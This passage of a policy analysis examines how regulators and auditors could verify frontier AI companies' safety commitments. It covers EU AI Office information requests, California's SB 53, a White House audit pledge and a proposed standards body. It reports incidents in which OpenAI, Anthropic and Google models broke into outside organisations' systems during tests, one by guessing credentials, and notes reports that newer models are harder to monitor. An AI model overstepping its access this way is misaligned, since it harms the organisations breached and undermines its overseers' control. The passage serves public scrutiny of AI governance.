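These are well-chosen questions, because public documents reveal especially little about the protection of model weights and the freedom of outside evaluators.

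Euractiv's figure of more than 30 companies is for questions about copyright. Virkkunen said only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions about safety and security. Some reports make the exercise sound larger than it was, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), whose headline refers to dozens of companies and to the summer's AI incidents.

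She did not name the companies at first. In October she told a group of news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, Inside IT reports. The inclusion of Chinese companies matters because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published no framework to score, but a regulator can ask them directly what they do.

Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some of them. A company that received no request may have satisfied the Office in private, or the Office may not have examined it closely yet, so a request should not be counted against a company.

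### Questions about escaped AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic faced more specific questions because of incidents during their tests. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews.

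The Commission later asked further questions, according to a spokesperson's account summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

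On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Asked about the incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could use its strongest power and "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission has not announced a recall, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that it had not previously raised the possibility in connection with specific incidents.

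Almost everything the public knows about these inquiries comes from interviews, speeches and press reports, which describe the topics of the questions but not the companies' answers. The dates of incident reports, for example, remain hidden. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The AI Office can compare the date of that notice with the EU Code's deadlines. To do the same, outsiders would need to know when OpenAI learned of its models' involvement and when it filed the report.

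### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers who spoke to the press in September and October doubted that it does.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case seems stronger for a model already on the market, because the company has a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. The OpenAI models included Sol, the company's flagship at the time, and an unreleased model. According to Cornelißen, the Commission has declined to say which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU.

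OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU Code, in which companies promise to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. An inspector could find that a company broke that promise during testing, but the company would face no legal penalty under the Act if a court found that the Act did not apply. If the exemption does cover internal tests, fines and formal decisions will be a poor guide to how companies behave before release, when much of the work in a safety framework takes place.

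The reported cases also leave out at least one similar incident. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as permitted. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes this incident alongside the other two. The reports about formal investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic, so counting investigations would make Google look better for reasons that may be unrelated to its conduct.

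### The size of the AI Office

The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pour Demain, a group that campaigns for strong enforcement, considered the Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The recommended number is more than four times as large, though the two figures may not cover the same jobs.

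METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of what the EU unit's 36 people could do. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If the whole unit did nothing else, it could run about fourteen projects of that size at once, enough to examine one question at each of the leading developers. That is more than a staff of 36 might seem able to do.

But METR was examining one question at a company that had agreed to help. The Code has ten commitments, some companies will contest the Office's requests, and their models change every few months. The Office can ease the shortage by appointing outside experts, though the best-qualified people often work for the companies or recently did. For now it will have to choose which commitments to check thoroughly and accept the companies' word on many of the rest.

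According to Uuk, an open letter to EU leaders from Pour Demain and other groups argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should develop the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. A company's answer to a request for information is also a declaration that someone has to check, although the threat of a fine makes it more credible than a blog post.

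### A checklist for Commitment 8

Compliance with the Code is easier to check where its duties are specific. In October 2026 the European Commission published its study of Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The study interprets the commitment by the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and its purpose. It also applies the EU law principles that demands should be proportionate and that rules should have practical effect. It then compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

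Companies must describe in their frameworks how they allocate four responsibilities, so outsiders can check at least part of the allocation from public text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such a check might work.

For **risk oversight**, the Code expects a board committee or a suitable independent body to supervise the whole system. Anthropic would probably meet this expectation. It does not have as strong a provision for a board committee as OpenAI, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports and can ask for more reviews. The board and the trust must also approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

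**Risk ownership** means managing risks directly. Under the Code, this would normally fall to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research. **Risk support and monitoring** means helping those executives and checking how they manage the risks. The person in charge of this support and monitoring should not also run research or product development.

Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer, but SaferAI could not tell from version 2.2 of the company's policy whether this person makes the risky decisions, as an owner, or checks them, as a monitor. Either way, the other role has no obvious holder. One person could hold both roles, but Anthropic would then have to explain why this was adequate when the Code prefers to separate them.

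**Risk assurance** means telling the board whether the system is good enough, based on an independent check. Anthropic's yearly outside review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, and SaferAI found no named audit function. Outside reviews of risk reports provide some of the missing assurance, so Anthropic would probably get partial credit.

Anthropic's framework would therefore do reasonably well on assigning responsibilities at the top of the organisation and less well on dividing work below that level. Google DeepMind's would do worse because it does not name its governance bodies. Either company may allocate responsibilities more clearly in documents it sends to the AI Office.

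An organisation chart and a few interviews could settle most of these doubts. They would be even more useful for checking the rest of Commitment 8, which requires companies to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. A company can easily promise both in a framework, but an inspector could check how much computing time the safety team requested last year and how much it received.

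The checklist is an interpretation and does not bind companies or courts. It is useful for measurement because two inspectors who use it should disagree less often than two who have only the Code's wording. But it covers only one of the ten commitments, and a comparable checklist for safety margins would be much harder to write.

### California's reliance on company frameworks

California relies more on the companies. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, explains this approach in terms of an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early could entrench ineffective rules and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims.

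Companies have published safety frameworks, but the means of verifying them are less developed. According to Singer and colleagues, California will need a stronger system for evaluating models, must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state is just beginning implementation, and its early decisions will include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

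How detailed the frameworks are will largely determine whether anyone can enforce them. Vague promises are hard to break, so a state that accepted them could report high compliance while learning very little about safety.

California will also publish less about individual companies than researchers would like. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish an anonymous yearly summary that combines information from different companies. The summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer reported them late.

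The Carnegie report also illustrates how few people have the relevant expertise. One of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI. Singer and colleagues disclose all three moves, which are not evidence of bias in the report. But a regulator that recruits from such a small field will often hire people who have worked for the companies or may want to.

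### Auditors that companies hire

Private auditors could do some of the work that governments lack the staff for. The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The pledge follows voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

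The audit scheme covers some companies that other schemes do not, including Meta and Nvidia. Neither company has signed the EU Code or reported to the OECD, so an outside audit would be a considerable change for them.

The order of the deadlines is odd, however. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls (the procedures for making sure staff follow company rules) are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due. An auditor who starts in December will have each company's own framework to work from but no common standard, so the first audits may be hard to compare.

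An audit of controls would also not test whether the controls are adequate. The invented company could pass the audit because its chief risk officer had reviewed the filter tests and signed the release, even if the filters were far too weak.

On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Such testing would address adequacy more directly than an audit of controls, because the testers would examine the models themselves.

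Hassabis took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as a model. It is a private body that writes rules for American brokers, collects fees from them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it, and most brokers must join. An AI body without an equivalent supervisor would have much less independence from its members. Without compulsory membership, a company could leave when it disliked a result.

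Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere has an interest in the matter, since its framework scored lowest in SaferAI's study, but Gomez raises a fair question about who writes the rules. Requirements that suit a company with hundreds of safety staff could be too expensive for a smaller one, even if its models are less dangerous. They could also be too lenient where the large companies find compliance hardest.

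The four schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who pays | What examiners may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU law, with the Code as a guide | The EU | Documents and models, by legal right | So far, mainly the topics of its questions |
| California's SB 53 | Each company, in its own framework | The state | Incident reports and evidence for enforcement | Frameworks, and anonymous incident summaries from 2027 |
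| White House pledge | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | The companies that hire the auditors | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Industry standards body | Still under discussion | Probably mostly industry | Models before release, under Hassabis's proposal | Not yet clear |

Only the EU scheme combines a common standard, public funding and a legal right to evidence. Its main weakness is in the last column.

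### How inspection could measure compliance

The case for inspection is strong in principle because every other measure of the gap depends on what companies choose to publish. An inspector can ask every company the same question and see the records behind the answers. Inspectors could also credit a company for security measures it has kept secret, and expose a company where nobody follows the well-written framework.

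Private auditors' dependence on their clients is a serious problem because there are so few AI companies to audit. If three audit firms split the six companies in the White House pledge equally, a firm that lost one client over a critical report would lose half its income from this work. Large accounting firms can afford to lose a client much more easily, yet accounting scandals have shown that auditors sometimes protect the companies that pay them.

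Companies could reduce the pressure on auditors to please them by paying into a common fund and letting a public body assign the auditors. Anthropic takes a small step in this direction by requiring its outside trust to approve reviewers. METR avoided the problem by accepting no payment, but an industry of auditors probably could not operate without fees.

The AI Office, like a compliance reviewer, could reduce secrecy by publishing useful results without revealing sensitive details. For each signatory, it could state whether independent evaluators tested its latest model, whether its incident reports arrived on time, and whether its framework has a tier that no model has reached. The Office may prefer to keep these results private because companies speak more freely in confidential dialogues. This helps improve conduct, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether conduct has improved.

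The August requests are a better starting point for measuring compliance than investigations that follow incidents, because the Commission wrote to several of the most advanced developers about the same subjects. Incident investigations cannot provide this measure because, like any count of known breaches, they penalise openness. If the Commission also put its August questions to the companies it already knows through private dialogues, and published comparable results, it would have the first measure of compliance based on evidence from inside the companies.
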